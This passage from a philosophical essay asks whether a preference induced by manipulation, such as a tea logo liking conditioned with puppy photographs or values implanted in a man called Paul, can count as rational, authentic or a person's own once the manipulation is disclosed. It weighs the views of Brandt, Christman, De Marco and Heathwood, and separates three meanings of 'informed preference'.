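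Such a test would be hard to control because each session would show Anna the logo again and remind her of the puppies, which might strengthen the liking. A comparison group would have to see the logo just as often without the explanation. Until someone runs such a test, the experiments do not refute Brandt's prediction that some conditioned desires would fade.

But if Anna's liking survives the fortnight, Brandt would have to call it rational. He accepted a similar result for likings that people learn so firmly in childhood that nothing can remove them: "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because an alcoholic who can't stop drinking after losing family, job and friends would then have a rational desire to drink, however well he understood the facts. Piper adds that Brandt treats information as relevant only if it affects the desire, so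 if medical research on the liver leaves someone's desire for alcohol unchanged, it has no bearing on whether that desire is rational.

Repeating the facts more often would not solve this problem, because a manipulator could make a desire pass Brandt's test by conditioning it more thoroughly.

Sennett suggests a third category. In this scheme, a desire is irrational if the facts would change it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would make no difference. Anna's liking would then be non-rational, which seems about right for a mild preference between teas. But the alcoholic's desire would also be non-rational, which seems too lenient.

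### When the judge has been manipulated too

Christman instead replies that the reflection itself must be free of anything that prevents normal self-awareness or guarantees a particular result, such as drugs, torture or an education that severely limits people's opportunities to ask questions. Someone who keeps an induced desire after reflection distorted in one of these ways fails his test.

If the scientists who implanted Paul's new values returned and told him everything, he would probably thank them, because he would compare his old self with his new one by the standards they gave him. De Marco notes that other implanted attitudes already wholly guided Paul's reflection on his new values, and that theories of this kind have yet to explain fully how someone like him could regain his freedom.

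De Marco contrasts Paul with Judith, in whom manipulators implant only a powerful desire to punch her friend Jane. Judith's other values are intact, so she can reflect on the desire and reject it. Anna is more like Judith, because the photographs changed how much she likes a logo but not her views on honesty, advertising and almost everything else. If she decides she doesn't mind liking the logo, she is judging by standards the experimenter did not supply.

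Christman therefore can't dismiss Anna's case as distorted reflection, since it would be circular to call her reflection distorted merely because the liking survived it. But he can accept that the photographs still influence her and say that the liking is hers anyway, because she would not disown it. The argument from persistence doesn't refute his test of whether a preference is a person's own, but it does show that we can't use the test to find out whether an influence has gone.

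Christman himself raises a harder problem for his view, which is that people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour and find flaws in evidence that portrays them badly. Anna may accept that the photographs swayed most participants but think that she likes the logo for its colours. Then she has never considered the real history of her liking, and her lack of alienation is little evidence of how she would feel if she did.

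Christman answers that his test concerns how things look from the person's own point of view, so it does not require accurate self-knowledge. That is in tension with his example of the kidnapped revolutionary, whose devotion is suspect because of a fact she can't see from that point of view.

### Slight likings and later reasons

A preference for one tea over another is minor compared with love for one's children. None of Mele's four conditions clearly applies to Anna, who never had values that ruled out liking this tea and did not undergo a radical change. According to De Marco, philosophers who think that bypassing a person's control can undermine freedom generally agree that slight changes do not. One of them compares such changes to the effect of bad digestion on a person's attention. Anna's choice to take the sample can therefore be free even if a coin toss produced her liking for the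 tea.

Laboratory experiments induce only slight preferences, which limits what they can show about deeper values. No ethics committee would let an experimenter implant parental love, so nobody knows whether it would survive disclosure. Deep values might be less likely to survive than a liking for a logo because they rest on beliefs that facts can contradict, or more likely to survive because so much else in a person's life depends on them.

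A strong desire can be worth satisfying even if it has a bad origin. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, describes someone who comes to want a vacuum device for cutting hair after watching late-night infomercials. If the buyer stays happy with the device, having it makes them better off, however objectionable the marketing was. The purchase may still be bad for them overall if it exceeds their budget, but that is unrelated to how the desire arose.

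Heathwood adds that calling a desire "inauthentic" can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. By this standard, Anna's liking is authentic unless it frustrates other strong wishes of hers, such as a wish not to be steered by advertising. The standard works less well for Paul, because the scientists erased the values that would have conflicted with his new ones. It implies that a more thorough manipulation would make the resulting desires more authentic. That may be acceptable in an account of what makes a life go well, which is Heathwood's subject. But anyone who thinks the scientists wronged Paul, even though his life is going better, needs another account of what he lost.

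People can also find good reasons for an induced preference later. In De Marco's version of a story by Mele, Paul has always valued his own happiness above all else, and the scientists left that value alone. Over the next year, he discovers that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare and his relationship with them. He now has a reason to keep his new values, based on something he cared about all along. That reason still depends partly on the scientists, because he might get less happiness from his children if the scientists had not made him care about them. But it is a better basis for calling the values his own than his approval on the first morning.

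Anna might similarly drink the tea for a month and come to enjoy the flavour. But people can find reasons for whatever they already favour, as the students who read about firefighters did, so she could check by trying both teas without seeing the packets. If she still preferred the first, she would have a reason for her choice that the photographs did not create, even if she would never have tried the tea without them.

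### What would an informed preference be?

People sometimes say that a choice should reflect a person's informed preference. After a manipulation, "informed preference" could mean what the person says they want once they know about it, what they would have wanted without it, or what they have reason to want, and these can differ.

Suppose the experimenter's table also has a peppermint tea, and Anna may take one packet home. After the explanation, she says she wants the first tea. Without the photographs, she would have chosen the second, because its logo is her favourite shade of green. But Anna has high blood pressure, and she doesn't know that the first and second teas both contain liquorice, which can raise it further.

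| Meaning of "informed preference" | Anna's tea | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| What she says she wants after being told | The first | Ask her |
| What she would have wanted without the manipulation | The second | Estimate it from people who never saw the photographs |
| What she has most reason to want | Peppermint | Check the ingredients and her health |

Parfit (2001) explains how a person can have a reason without knowing it. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know this, it would be irrational for you to take it, even though you have most reason to do so. Similarly, Anna's choice of the first tea may be sensible given what she knows, even though the peppermint would be better for her.

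Disclosure experiments compare the average preference people report after learning of the manipulation with the average they would have had without it. Even a persistence share of zero therefore doesn't show that any particular person has returned to the preference they would have had, or that they now want what they have reason to want.

The preference a person would have had without the manipulation is not always worth restoring. Without the scientists, Paul would have bought a car instead of helping his daughter. Without the photographs, Anna would have chosen a tea for its green logo, which is no better a guide to what is in the packet than a photograph of a puppy.

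There is a stronger case for relying on what people want after they learn the truth, because this lets them speak for themselves. Christman argues that citizens should have the authority to state their own values in public debate, even though they often misunderstand themselves. That authority does not depend on knowing what caused their values, so Anna can have the final say about which tea she takes home. The experimenter should still tell her about the liquorice. Learning about it may well change her mind, even though learning the full story of the photographs did not.
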